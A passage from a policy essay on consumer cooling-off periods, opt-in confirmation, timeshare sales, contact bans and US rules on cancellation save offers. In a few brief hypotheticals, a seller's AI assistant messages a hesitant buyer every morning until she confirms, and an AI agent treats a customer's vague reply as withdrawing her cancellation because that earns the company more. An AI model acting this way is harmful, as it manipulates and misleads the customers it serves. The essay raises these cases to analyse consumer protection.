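|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cancel | 3 business days | 14 days | 10 business days |
| Clock starts | At signing | At delivery for goods, at signing for services | At signing |
| Refund due | Within 10 business days | Within 14 days | Immediately |
| Visits the buyer invited | Covered | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Main exclusions | Home sales under $25, land, insurance, securities | Custom-made goods, food that spoils, urgent repairs the buyer asked for | Sales of $100 or less |

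A buyer who signed on Monday would have until midnight on Thursday to cancel under the US rule, a day less than the battery buyer has. In Australia, she would normally have until the Monday two weeks later.

When a cooling-off period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, 82% of people who had bought from a direct seller received the goods only after the three-day US period had ended. The US right to cancel can therefore protect these buyers from a hasty decision, but not from faults they discover only after delivery. Sellers have a good reason to wait until the period ends, since they don't want to take back used goods. During the cooling-off period, Australian law forbids sellers to take payment and, in most cases, to supply anything.

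Buyers can get longer to cancel if the seller doesn't tell them they have the right to. The Australian state of Victoria gave them six months, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009). The extra time helps only buyers who learn of the right some other way.

Nobody seems to have worked out how long a buyer needs to reconsider. Sovern found that US lawmakers largely chose three days on intuition. Witnesses who wanted five or seven days had no real evidence either. A longer period also makes satisfied buyers wait longer for their goods.

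### How often buyers cancel

In a 1969 study in the *Yale Law Journal*, only seven of the Connecticut dealers questioned said that any customer had used a one-day right to cancel. In the FTC's 1981 survey, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home, at work or at a sales party in the previous year, and found that none had used the right to cancel. In a companion survey, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

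For Sovern's own survey in 2010, three assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that probably had to offer a cooling-off period. Of these, 200 agreed to answer, and 155 of them said they gave customers written notice of the period. Among the businesses that gave notice, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. All the respondents were home improvement contractors or gyms, because companies that sell only door to door had become too rare to survey. The low response rate is also a problem because, as Sovern acknowledges, sellers who use high-pressure tactics were probably the least willing to talk about cancellations.

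The survey's most useful result is that 53% of businesses that only handed over the written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. One seller who didn't mention it explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Many people don't read contracts, so they may first learn of the right when the seller mentions it. Hearing about it from the seller may also make cancelling seem acceptable.

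However, the businesses chose whether to mention the right to cancel. One contractor told customers about it when they were "hemming and hawing", and hesitant customers are more likely to cancel whether or not anyone tells them they can. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect of telling customers about the right. Even among sellers who did mention it, 57% reported that fewer than 1% of buyers, or none, cancelled.

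Sovern recommends that lawmakers require both written and spoken notice, and suggests that sellers record the spoken notice to prove they gave it. An AI assistant could tell every new customer the deadline for cancelling at almost no cost, and the transcript would show whether it had.

Consumer Affairs Victoria estimated from 1,500 telephone interviews that about 8% of the state's consumers had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This is much higher than the US figures but doesn't contradict them. The US figures are shares of contracts, while this is a share of people, each of whom may have signed several contracts. It also covers houses, cars and telephone sales as well as doorstep sales.

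People who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the deadline. The researchers also interviewed 22 traders, who mostly accepted the rules but saw little point in them for retirement villages and building work. Negotiations in those trades are long, and buyers who withdraw do so before they sign. The right to cancel is most useful for quick sales, such as those made on the doorstep.

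In the same survey, 91% of consumers called cooling-off periods an important safety net, but people who value the right may still not use it when they need to.

Businesses once expected that the right to cancel would cost them a lot. In 1968 Amway's general counsel told senators that a cooling-off law would bring "a total destruction of our industry". By 2010, 83% of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about costs said that the right had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant who objected sold fresh fish and couldn't reclaim it in time from buyers who cancelled. The low costs help the case for the rule, but they are also to be expected because hardly anyone uses the right.

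### The same inertia under opposite defaults

During a cooling-off period, status quo bias favours the seller. An experiment from Deakin University in Australia suggests that the remedy is not as simple as reversing the default so that the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it.

A consumer group commissioned the study, and 759 people took part online. Nobody switched under a cooling-off rule or under a rule that required people to opt in without any prompt, but 30% switched when they were contacted.

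A person who does nothing stays in the contract under a cooling-off period but ends up without one under an unprompted opt-in. Most participants did nothing under either rule, probably because they tended not to take an extra step, whatever it would have led to. If silence had shown what they wanted, most people under the first rule would have wanted the contract and most under the second would not, and similar groups are very unlikely to differ like that. The result for people who were contacted fits this explanation, since the prompt required an answer.

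The zeros come from an online survey, whose participants had no salesperson in the hall and far less at stake than someone who owes 6,000 dollars. Some may have done nothing simply because the outcome hardly mattered to them. A real buyer would probably remember to confirm if they badly wanted the battery, or look for the form if they dreaded the bill. The experiment also can't show whether the people who switched had already wanted to or whether the contact changed their minds.

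The New Daily (2016) reported that the study led the Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian advocacy group, to call for a "double opt-in", which would require buyers to agree a second time several days after the sales pitch. In a submission the same year, the Consumer Action Law Centre (2016) called the existing cooling-off protection inadequate and an opt-in approach "far more effective". The experiment gives better support for the claim that existing protection is inadequate than for the claim that an opt-in would be far more effective. An opt-in rule would stop more unwanted sales, but if people are as passive as the participants were, it would also stop sales that buyers wanted.

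The effect of contacting a buyer would depend largely on who contacts her. A neutral message asking her to choose would help her decide, but a seller could use the message to press her to confirm. Sellers also can't rely on reminders to overcome inertia. At the European newspaper that tested both automatic renewal and automatic cancellation, far fewer readers went on to pay when their trial was cancelled automatically, despite a renewal link and several follow-up emails.

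### How sellers may respond to the right

At the FTC's hearings, Senator Frank Moss argued that a cooling-off period would make high-pressure selling pointless. A salesperson would gain nothing by rushing a buyer into signing if the purchase also had to make sense to her three days later.

In *The Unintended Consequence of Doorstep Consumer Protection* (2012), Hoeppner concludes that the right to cancel a doorstep sale gives sellers a reason to choose persuasion methods whose effects last. A signature is no longer enough, because the buyer must still feel committed when the cooling-off period ends. Hoeppner concentrates on reciprocation, the feeling that a favour calls for a favour in return, and on buyers' wish to be consistent.

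In the battery case, the salesperson might spend an hour measuring the garage for free, then ask the buyer to fill in the order form by hand and say aloud why she wants the battery. None of this feels like pressure on Monday, but by Wednesday cancelling would mean letting down someone who had been kind to her and going back on her own words.

The 1981 consumer survey offers a little evidence for this. Among dissatisfied buyers who took no action, 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. But the survey had only 28 dissatisfied buyers, and their reluctance doesn't show that salespeople changed their methods because of the rule. Nobody seems to have compared sales scripts from before and after a cooling-off law, which would be a much better test.

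The right to cancel can also help close a sale. "You can always cancel" makes signing feel safe, and research that Sovern cites suggests that people overestimate how likely they are to follow through. In the 2010 survey, 31% of businesses thought the right made customers more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not.

Economists Christian Michel and André Stenzel have modelled sellers' responses to a cooling-off period. Their buyers have projection bias, which means that they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. A common way to write this is:

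predicted value = α × value now + (1 − α) × value later

Here α ranges from 0, for someone who predicts her later view correctly, to 1, for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does now. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the battery seems worth 7,000 dollars to the buyer while the salesperson is in the hall, but only 5,000 dollars once she has calmed down. If α is 0.5, on Monday she predicts that it will be worth 6,000 dollars, so she will sign at any price up to that. If she has no right to cancel, the seller charges 6,000 dollars and she ends up 1,000 dollars worse off.

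Now give her the right, and suppose that the time and awkwardness of cancelling are worth 300 dollars to her. At a price of p, keeping the battery leaves her with 5,000 − p, and cancelling leaves her with −300. She keeps the battery if:

5,000 − p ≥ −300, or p ≤ 5,300

She would cancel at 6,000 dollars, so the seller does better to charge 5,300 dollars if he can still make a profit at that price. She keeps the battery, and the right to cancel has saved her 700 dollars without her using it.

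If she would pay 1,200 dollars to avoid the trouble of cancelling, perhaps because nobody answers the phone and she dreads an argument, she will keep the battery at any price up to 6,200 dollars. Here too she doesn't cancel, but the seller can go on charging 6,000 dollars, so the right to cancel does nothing for her.

### Content buyers, better offers or a failed right

The example shows why a low cancellation rate is hard to interpret. A seller can bring the rate to zero by cutting his price or by making cancelling miserable.

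A third explanation, from Fred McChesney's 1984 criticism of the FTC's rule, is that buyers were content, which would mean the rule addressed a small problem. In the 1981 survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchases, and only seven people reported being dissatisfied before the product arrived. Many companies had also let customers cancel before the law required it. Of 43 executives who said their company had such a policy before 1974, 86% said it allowed more than three days.

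Sovern doubts that the right to cancel has improved sellers' behaviour, because cancellations are rare and so unlikely to deter an unscrupulous merchant. This doesn't quite follow, since in the example above the threat of cancellation lowers the price even though nobody cancels. But the threat works only if buyers would cancel an overpriced contract, and the evidence on inertia and unread notices suggests that many wouldn't. That makes the optimistic version of the model hard to believe for doorstep sales in general.

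A better test would compare how many buyers with and without the right to cancel regret their purchases. The 1981 survey tried this for telephone sales, where only some states gave buyers the right. In those states, 77% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70% elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it, so the difference is weak evidence that the right had an effect.

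### Australia's plan for an opt-in model

Recent evidence from Australia casts doubt on the idea that nearly all buyers are content. In July 2026 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission published a review of unsolicited selling, which includes sales by telephone and in public places as well as on the doorstep. About 28% of consumers surveyed had bought something this way in the previous two years. About 40% of these buyers had regretted a purchase, and more than 60% had had problems with one. Common purchases included solar panels and home energy devices, which often cost more than $1,000.

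Some buyers only come to regret a purchase after the cooling-off period ends, for instance when an installation turns out to be faulty, so these figures don't mean that 40% would have cancelled within ten business days. Still, with this much regret, it's unlikely that few people cancel simply because few are unhappy.

Many buyers may not have known they could cancel. Only 63% said the salesperson had told them of the cooling-off period, and 54% said they had received a written copy of the agreement. The law requires both. Some may have forgotten being told, but the ACCC concluded that breaches were frequent and recommended replacing the cooling-off period with an opt-in model. Under that model, the buyer would have to confirm the sale within a set time, separately from the sales interaction, before the contract took effect or the seller could process any payment.

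In 1970, before the FTC's rule, the National Consumer Law Center in the United States drafted a model law under which buyers owed nothing for a sale made away from the seller's premises unless they confirmed it in writing.

Under a cooling-off period, a salesperson who never mentions the right to cancel is more likely to keep the sale. The ACCC's proposed opt-in model would reverse this incentive, because a seller would be more likely to lose the sale if the buyer didn't know they had to confirm it. Sellers would then benefit from giving honest notice, and the regulator would have less need to catch those who don't.

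Consumer groups wanted a ban on unsolicited selling. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms*, chief executive Stephanie Tonkin objects that an opt-in model would work only if salespeople who have broken the law before started to obey it. The centre took a weaker position in 2016, when it asked for an opt-in rule itself. Energy Consumers Australia was also disappointed that the regulator stopped short of a ban, according to its *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026).

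Tonkin has a point, because a salesperson who doesn't hand over the contract might also stand beside the buyer while she taps "confirm" on her phone, or confirm for her. The British committee that proposed the original cooling-off period in 1962 similarly worried that an overbearing salesman might lie to the finance company about the order of events. An opt-in model needs a confirmation that the seller can't fake or supervise.

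The ACCC replies that its approach preserves unsolicited selling for the minority of consumers who value it. It also recommends higher penalties and a review within two years of the changes taking effect. Jacobson notes in *Digital lead generation review* that a general ban on unfair trading practices will begin on 1 July 2027. The ACCC expects the ban and its proposed changes to reinforce each other.

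In 2016 an industry representative said opt-in rules would disadvantage consumers and further burden an already heavily regulated trade. Some small solar businesses told the regulator that up to 80% of their trade came from unsolicited selling and that they wouldn't be in the market without it. Businesses also argued that unsolicited approaches bring people useful information and offers, but 80% of the consumers surveyed agreed that this rarely happens.

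The solar businesses' worry is serious if buyers are as passive as the people in the Deakin experiment. A company that depends on doorstep sales could lose customers who wanted the product but never got round to confirming. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to chase buyers than under a cooling-off period, when it does best if they forget about the purchase.

The ACCC's announcement of the proposal contains no limit on such contact. The battery company could have its AI assistant write to the buyer every morning until she confirmed, answering each new doubt she raised. How much the proposed model protects her could depend on whether those messages count as part of the "sales interaction".

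## Timeshare rules and other bans on payment or contact while a buyer decides

Few doorstep buyers cancel, but timeshare buyers often do. A timeshare gives its owner the use of holiday accommodation for a period every year, or points to exchange for stays, usually under a contract that lasts decades. Australian buyers cancelled 24% of timeshare sales in the 2018–19 financial year, according to *Review of policy settings for regulating time-sharing schemes* (2020) by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates timeshares there. Most of the American businesses in Sovern's survey that gave written notice of the right to cancel put their own cancellation rate below 1%.

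Some timeshare laws also ban sellers from taking any money while the buyer can still withdraw. Rules in other trades temporarily ban sellers from contacting people at all.

### A gift, a long presentation and an offer for today

Timeshare sellers usually start by offering people a gift for attending a sales presentation. Legal publisher Nolo's *Timeshares FAQ* lists half-price parasailing, a free hotel stay and a free gourmet meal as examples. For ASIC's *Timeshare* (2019), researchers interviewed 50 Australians who had been through the sales process. Sellers had offered all of them an incentive to attend, and they went mainly to collect it. Nearly all expected a sales pitch, but few knew it would be for a timeshare.

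During the two to three hours of the session, people heard about the product, chose a membership and signed. The seller offered extras available only that day, and if a couple hesitated, a more senior salesperson often joined in and offered more. Couples attended together, so the seller could deal with one partner's doubts in front of the other before the two had talked alone. Some sellers gave buyers champagne or took their photograph in front of the other guests. Most buyers received the full pack of documents only after signing.

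New members paid an average of 23,000 Australian dollars upfront, then about 800 dollars a year for up to 80 years. Nearly half borrowed to buy, although none of those interviewed had expected to need a loan when they arrived.

Sellers also used the right to cancel as a selling point, since it answers the most obvious objection to signing on the spot. One woman remembered a salesperson telling her that the contract was "not binding" because it had a cooling-off period.

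### Why some buyers withdraw and others don't

*Cooling off and backing out* (Sparks, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) links timeshare buyers' withdrawal to five reasons: the product didn't suit their circumstances, they came to doubt its value, they looked again at what they could afford, they thought back over the sales presentation, or people around them urged caution. The study was exploratory and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common each reason is. The fourth reason suggests that a seller's methods can count against the sale once the buyer has left the presentation.

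The people ASIC's researchers interviewed gave similar reasons, and described how differently they felt once they were home. One man recalled wondering why he and his partner had bought a membership while in "that euphoric feeling of being on holidays". Others had never wanted a membership and knew as they signed that they would cancel. They signed partly because it was less awkward than walking out. "We just sign and get out of the room," one woman said. Some of the 24% may therefore have had no second thoughts, because they had decided against the timeshare before they signed.

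Most of those who kept their membership had never considered cancelling. They had not yet tried to book anything, so they had no reason to be disappointed. Some were still on holiday when the cancellation period ended. Others assumed they had a month to cancel, but sellers in the industry's association had to give them only seven days, and other sellers 14.

In 2019, 20,042 people applied to buy, and 3,469 of them (17%) cancelled in time. Sellers let another 1,277 leave after the deadline, though ASIC doesn't know how many of these had been waiting for a decision on a loan. Inertia seems weaker when the bill is 23,000 dollars than when it is a few hundred, but some buyers who should have cancelled may not have. About a year later, the consumer group CHOICE surveyed more than 350 timeshare members, and almost 30% said they would like to leave but couldn't (*Timeshare industry complaint*),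 though unhappy members may have been more willing to answer.

A seller could try to save sales by phoning buyers before the cancellation deadline. There is little published evidence that timeshare sellers do this, and few of the Australians who cancelled reported any trouble. A call could also backfire by reminding a buyer that she can still cancel.

Hiding the right to cancel would be safer for the seller. *Kellough v Westgate Resorts complaint* (2020) alleges that a US timeshare company gave its staff a document folder with a "secret pocket" where they could conceal the notice of this right. That is only an accusation, but in an earlier case against the same company, a trial court found fraud and breaches of state timeshare law and let the buyers undo the contract, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' summary in *Nathan B. Overton et al. v. Westgate Resorts, LTD., L.P. et al*.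 These buyers had travelled to Gatlinburg, Tennessee, hoping to buy a timeshare, but they said salespeople still spent almost eight hours with them that day, according to *Punitive damages affirmed in Tennessee fraud case*, a post on the law blog Day on Torts.

### European and Florida law

The main European timeshare law, the European Union's *Directive 2008/122/EC* (2009), covers contracts of more than a year that give a consumer the right to use overnight accommodation for more than one period. Florida's timeshare law is in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023).

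| | European Union | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw | 14 calendar days | 10 calendar days |
| Clock starts | At signing, or when the buyer gets the contract if that is later | At signing, or when the buyer gets the last required document if that is later |
| Payment during that time | Banned | Allowed, with a refund if the buyer cancels |
| Charge for withdrawing | None | A share of the price for any benefits already received |
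| Giving up the right | Not possible | Not possible, and asking a buyer to do so is unlawful |

European rules require the invitation to make clear that the event is a sales event. Before the buyer signs, the seller has to point out the right to withdraw, how long it lasts and the ban on payment. The buyer signs those clauses separately and receives a standard withdrawal form. If the seller never supplies the form, the right lasts for a year and 14 days. The separate signature makes it harder for a seller to stay silent about the right, as many of the businesses Sovern studied did. It may help less when a tired buyer signs wherever the salesperson points.

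Both laws stop buyers from signing away their right to cancel. Without this rule, a seller could ask for a waiver at the end of the presentation, when buyers find it hardest to refuse. TUG, a group for timeshare owners, reports that some salespeople in Mexico have asked for one even though it has no legal effect there. In Florida, if a buyer signs a waiver and the sale goes through, she can undo the sale for up to a year after her cancellation period would have ended. If the seller completes the sale before that period ends, she has up to five years. A similar rule for home batteries would stop the battery company from hiding a waiver behind its "Keep my order" link.

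The European directive also covers holiday discount clubs that people join for more than a year. Members pay in equal yearly instalments, and the club must send a written request at least 14 days before each one is due. From the second instalment on, a member can leave without penalty within 14 days of getting the request, so the request also serves as a reminder that they can leave. The directive gives timeshare owners no such yearly exit, though they are often bound for much longer.

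### What a payment freeze changes

During the withdrawal period, European sellers may not take a deposit, a guarantee or a signed acknowledgement of debt, or have money set aside in the buyer's account. They also may not have the buyer pay someone else instead. If the buyer withdraws, any loan arranged through the seller also ends, at no cost to her.

A buyer may feel that she has already spent her deposit, even though it's refundable and so isn't a sunk cost. A payment freeze stops this feeling from pushing her to go ahead, but it doesn't address the three hours she spent at the presentation or her sense that she owes the seller something for the hotel stay. The experiments on sunk cost had mixed results, so it's hard to say how many more people would withdraw for this reason alone.

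A freeze can also help buyers who don't have this bias. Suppose a couple pay 23,000 dollars upfront, then decide that the membership is worth only 21,000 dollars to them. If they keep it, they lose 2,000 dollars. If they are sure of a refund, cancelling costs them nothing. But if they see a 10% chance that the seller won't pay, cancelling has an expected cost of:

0.10 × 23,000 = 2,300 dollars

If buyers had already paid and doubted they would get a refund, it would be sensible for them to keep a membership they no longer think is worth its price. If they had paid nothing, they would cancel. In Florida, a timeshare seller normally has 20 days to pay a refund after the buyer asks for it, so the buyer has to give up the timeshare before knowing whether the money will come.

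A freeze does not change the default. A European buyer who does nothing for 14 days is still bound, whereas under an opt-in model she would not be, so status quo bias still favours the seller. Having to pay after the 14 days gives her another chance to notice what she has agreed to, but by then she can no longer withdraw for free.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the payment ban separately. According to the European Parliament's *Protection of consumers*, the European Commission evaluated the directive using checks of national laws, consumer complaints and an outside study with an online survey, interviews and five workshops. The directive brought in other changes at the same time, including new information rules, so this kind of evidence can't show how much the payment ban contributed.

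ASIC considered delaying the start of the cooling-off period until holidaymakers got home or learned whether they had a loan. It also considered an opt-in model, which sellers said would cut their sales dramatically. It adopted neither, and kept the existing period while it considered a deferred sales model, under which nobody could buy on the day of the presentation. Deferring sales would reduce the pressure more directly than a freeze does. Sellers couldn't credibly say an offer was "today only" if the law banned same-day sales, and people who just wanted to leave the room would no longer have to sign something first. Most of the people interviewed for ASIC said they would have benefited from walking away before committing.

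### Fraud aimed at owners who want to leave

Once the period ends, other companies market to owners who regret buying, offering to resell the timeshare or get them out of the contract. The Florida Attorney General's Office warns that resale companies are likely to claim that the local market is "hot" and that they have more buyer requests than they can handle. The Better Business Bureau's *Unpacking timeshare and vacation club sales* (2023) reports deceptive exit schemes and scams by impostors. *Attorney General Ellison cracks down on “timeshare exit” companies* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, urges older residents in particular to be careful and reminds them that charging an upfront fee for debt settlement is illegal in the state.

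The same owner can lose money twice. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) describes fraudsters who take a fee for a sale that never happens, then sell the owner's details to a second fraudster. The second poses as a government agent or lawyer and offers to recover the money for another fee. These warnings show how the frauds work, but not how many owners fall for them.

European rules also bar a company that helps someone resell a timeshare from taking any money until the sale takes place or the resale contract ends. This stops fraudsters from collecting upfront fees, while honest brokers still get paid.

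Any system that detects second thoughts also produces a list of people who want to get out of a commitment. The original seller would like to win them back, and an exit company would pay to reach them. If a contact ban applied only to the original seller, anyone else with the list could still contact them.

### Rules that impose silence

Contact bans already exist in several trades. They differ in what triggers the silence, how long it lasts and what companies may still send.

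| Rule | Trigger | Length | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian doorstep sales | Householder asks the seller to leave | At least 30 days | Offers from other suppliers |
| US do-not-call registry | Person registers a number | Until they remove it or give it up | Political calls, surveys, calls from companies they have recently dealt with |
| Request to one US company | Person tells it to stop calling | No end date in the FTC's rule | Calls that aren't selling anything |
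| British self-exclusion from gambling | Gambler asks a company to shut them out | At least six months | General advertising that isn't aimed at them |
| British gambling withdrawals | Gambler asks for their money | Until the company pays | New deposits, ordinary marketing |

The Australian Consumer Law requires a doorstep seller to leave immediately when asked and bars the seller from contacting that person about the sale for at least 30 days afterward. This rule wouldn't help the battery buyer, because it protects people who refuse, and she let the salesperson stay and signed before she hesitated.

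The American registry has a similar gap. A company can call a registered number for 18 months after the person's last purchase or payment, and for three months after an enquiry, unless the person has told that company to stop. People with second thoughts have usually just bought something or asked about it, so the registry still allows calls from the company most eager to keep them. For marketing emails, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 gives a company ten business days to act on a request to stop, but the American cooling-off period for doorstep sales lasts only three. If a buyer unsubscribed on the day she signed, the company could legally keep sending her sales emails until well after her right to cancel had expired.

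Britain's gambling rules are stricter. Once someone excludes themselves, the company has two days to take them off its marketing lists. Even after the exclusion ends, it can't resume marketing until the person takes a positive step to return. Without that rule, a company could write "Welcome back!" on the first day after six months, reaching many people just as their protection ended.

The rule on gambling withdrawals is the closest to a ban on winning back customers who cancel. Online gambling companies used to leave a request for winnings pending, sometimes for days, and let the gambler cancel it and bet the money instead. In 2020 the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, told companies to stop offering this, and it made the ban permanent in 2021. Because gamblers can no longer reverse a request, companies can't persuade them to do so, and no one has to judge whether a message is manipulative.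 Someone who still wants to bet can deposit the money again after it arrives, and loses only a little time.

That last feature doesn't apply to every contract. If the battery company had to cancel at once and the buyer then learned that wiring was included after all, she could sign again, but perhaps at a higher price or with a later installation date. The feature applies well to monthly subscriptions, which people can usually restart in a minute.

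A ban on all contact would also stop sellers from sending the prompt that gets some people to decide. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that some people in the Deakin University experiment responded only when the seller contacted them. A ban should at least let the seller state the deadline plainly and answer the buyer's questions.

### How US courts treat bans on selling

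In the United States, a contact ban would have to survive the First Amendment, which protects truthful advertising, though less than political speech. It does not protect misleading advertising. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a state that restricts truthful advertising for something legal must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest. Since 1989, the Supreme Court has also required the restriction to be a reasonable fit for that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

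Three cases about professionals looking for clients show how much evidence a state needs. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old in hospital, where she lay in traction after a car accident, and asked to represent her. He also visited her passenger, another 18-year-old, at home and secretly recorded her agreeing to let him represent her. The next day the passenger's mother told him they didn't want to sue anyone, but he insisted that her daughter had made a binding agreement.

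Ohio suspended him indefinitely, and the Supreme Court upheld the punishment. The state didn't have to prove that he had harmed either woman. In the Court's view, a lawyer who seeks paid work face to face can press for an answer on the spot, without giving the person time to compare options or reflect. Such meetings also happen in private, so regulators can't easily find out afterwards what the lawyer said. Ohio could therefore prohibit the practice in circumstances likely to cause harm.

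Florida banned accountants from approaching business clients in person without an invitation. Scott Fane, who had built up a practice this way in New Jersey, challenged the ban and won in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). The state argued that accountants who solicited clients might compromise their independence. But it had no studies or examples from Florida, and its main support was a statement by a former chairman of its accountancy board. The Supreme Court held that a state can't rely on speculation and must show that the harm is real and that the ban will reduce it to a material degree.

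The Court also explained why *Ohralik* didn't decide the case. It reasoned that lawyers learn to persuade, while accountants learn to be independent and objective. Fane's prospects were experienced business owners, and he met them at their own offices, where they could easily tell him to leave.

*Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) concerned a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days after an accident before writing to victims or their relatives to offer their services. The Court upheld the rule five to four. This time the state had evidence, from a 106-page summary of a two-year study by the Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers. In one survey of people who had received such letters, 45% thought the letters were designed to take advantage of gullible or unstable people, and about a quarter said the letter had made them angry. The Bar also submitted complaints and newspaper articles.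 The majority also noted that the ban was short, and that injured people could still find lawyers through television, billboards and the telephone directory.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought this evidence was poor. The summary gave few details about sample sizes and didn't explain how the researchers had chosen respondents. Kennedy also objected that injured people may need a lawyer quickly, while evidence is fresh, and that the rule still let the other side's insurers and lawyers approach them in the meantime. This last objection applies to any contact ban that covers only one kind of sender.

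### What this means for an AI contact ban

A state wouldn't need a randomised trial to defend a ban on AI sales messages during a cooling-off period. Surveys and complaints were enough for five justices in 1995, even though the surveys were weak. But the state would need evidence of this specific harm. The experiments with companion apps show that a chatbot can delay a goodbye by about a minute, and the book experiment shows that it can steer people who are still choosing. Neither shows that AI talks people out of cancelling contracts they would be better off without. A state that relied only on these experiments would have a stronger case than Florida had in *Edenfield*, but it might still lose.

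Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Regulators could survey people an AI system contacted after they asked to cancel, as the Florida Bar surveyed people who had received lawyers' letters. Regulators could also require companies to report how many of those people later tried to cancel again.

The state would also have to explain why it had singled out AI, since a human employee could send the same words. It could answer that AI can bring sales pressure to many people who were previously unprofitable to call. It could also argue that an agent trained to make sales, as Tannenbaum's was, is more like the lawyers whom the Court described as trained in persuasion than like the accountants it contrasted with them.

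On the other hand, a chat window has little in common with a hospital visit. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the Court struck down a ban on targeted letters from lawyers, largely because people can put a letter aside or throw it away. A text message from the battery company is much like a letter. A chatbot that answers each objection within seconds is more like a visitor, although the buyer can still close the window. A voice agent that calls her is even closer to *Ohralik*, so a ban on calls would probably be easier to defend than a ban on emails.

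A harder problem is justifying the ban. Florida wanted to protect the privacy of injured and grieving people, and to stop lawyers from damaging their profession's reputation by intruding on them. A buyer who is unsure about a battery is neither injured nor grieving. If a legislature says it wants to stop companies from changing her mind, the ban will conflict with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which held that a state may not suppress speech because it is too persuasive. The legislature would do better to say it wants to stop companies from misleading people or wearing them down until the deadline passes, and to show that companies do this.

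Contact bans are easier to defend in court when people request them themselves. In *Rowan v. United States Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. A federal appeals court relied partly on the same idea in 2004 when it upheld the do-not-call registry, which blocks calls only to people who have asked not to get them. A payment freeze should be even easier to defend, because it regulates when the seller can take payment and leaves the seller free to talk.

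If the battery buyer had written "Cancel my contract and stop messaging me", a state could probably enforce her request without proving anything about AI. But she only asked how to cancel, so a rule that stopped the company from messaging her at that point would be the legislature's choice, and the state would need evidence that the messages do harm.

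## Counter-offers to people who ask to cancel

Someone who asks to cancel a subscription has contacted the company herself, so a contact ban can't prevent the conversation. The company has to reply, and it can include a counter-offer, or "save offer." Laws on save offers therefore deal mainly with what a company may show a customer before it stops charging her, and how she can skip it.

### Three ways to cancel

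Suppose a woman wants to cancel her monthly subscription to a film service. If she phones, an employee will probably ask why, make an offer and close the account only after she turns it down. If she uses the website, the offer may appear between the "Cancel" button and the button that confirms the cancellation. If an AI agent handles her request, it can put an offer or an argument in any of its replies.

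| Route | Where the save offer comes | When the cancellation takes effect | If she gives up halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | After she gives her reason | When the employee records it | She keeps paying and may have no record of the call |
| Web form | On a page before the final button | When she clicks the final button | She may think she has cancelled |
| AI agent | In any reply | When the system decides she has confirmed | She keeps paying, though a transcript shows her request |

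On a website, a customer can easily press "Cancel" and close the tab without realizing that she hasn't finished cancelling. An AI agent has to interpret what she writes. If she answers a discount offer with "I'll think about it", the agent could treat her request to cancel as withdrawn or as still standing, and the company earns more if the agent treats it as withdrawn.

A company could process the cancellation first and make its offer afterwards. The customer would then have to act to come back, so if she did nothing, her decision to cancel would stand.

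### The federal rule that lost its limit on save offers

In 2023 the FTC proposed that sellers get a customer's consent before making a counter-offer. They could ask, for example, whether she would like to consider a cheaper plan. If she declined, they would have to cancel immediately. Her consent would cover only that attempt to cancel. The FTC reasoned that a customer who tired of the offers could hang up or close the browser and cancel on a second attempt. This protection is weak because she would have to start again and might put it off for months.

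Some commenters wanted stricter limits. Hoofnagle proposed a "one-time 'no' rule", under which a seller would have to accept a customer's first request to cancel without trying to change their mind. A group of state attorneys general asked the FTC to ban or restrict offers that customers must answer before they can cancel.

Dozens of customers also wrote in. One spent nearly half an hour insisting on cancelling a radio subscription before the company hung up. Another had to listen to a sales pitch for a two-year subscription. Businesses replied that customers might miss lower prices, and that asking for consent to present a counter-offer would add a step to cancelling. The trade association for cable companies said that some customers need a warning, for example that they will lose access to emergency services.

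The FTC dropped the consent requirement from its final rule in 2024. It concluded that the requirement could stop sellers from warning customers that they would lose data, or from offering concessions customers would want. Much of this problem came from the draft's broad definition of a "save", and a narrower definition could have exempted warnings about lost data.

Businesses had also argued that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The FTC rejected this argument, citing the 2004 appeals court decision that upheld the do-not-call registry. The comparison is fair because both measures let the customer decide whether to hear a sales pitch, although a customer who asks to cancel has started the conversation.

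The FTC planned to consult again on save offers, but a court struck down its entire click-to-cancel rule first. On 8 July 2025, six days before sellers had to comply in full, the Eighth Circuit held that the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis required by law. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025), the judges added that they did not endorse unfair and deceptive practices. Because the court ruled on procedural grounds, the FTC is free to try again.

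In February 2026 the FTC (2026) formally restored the earlier rule, which dates from 1973. It covers only plans that send members goods unless they decline them, such as book clubs. By the agency's estimate, it covered just 25 sellers in 2024.

The next month, the FTC opened a new consultation, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The agency asks whether it is unfair or deceptive to offer customers incentives to stay "instead of promptly honoring" a request to cancel. It also asks what share of customers accept these offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who decline. Seven years after it began work on the last rule, the agency apparently still lacked good figures on this. Complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

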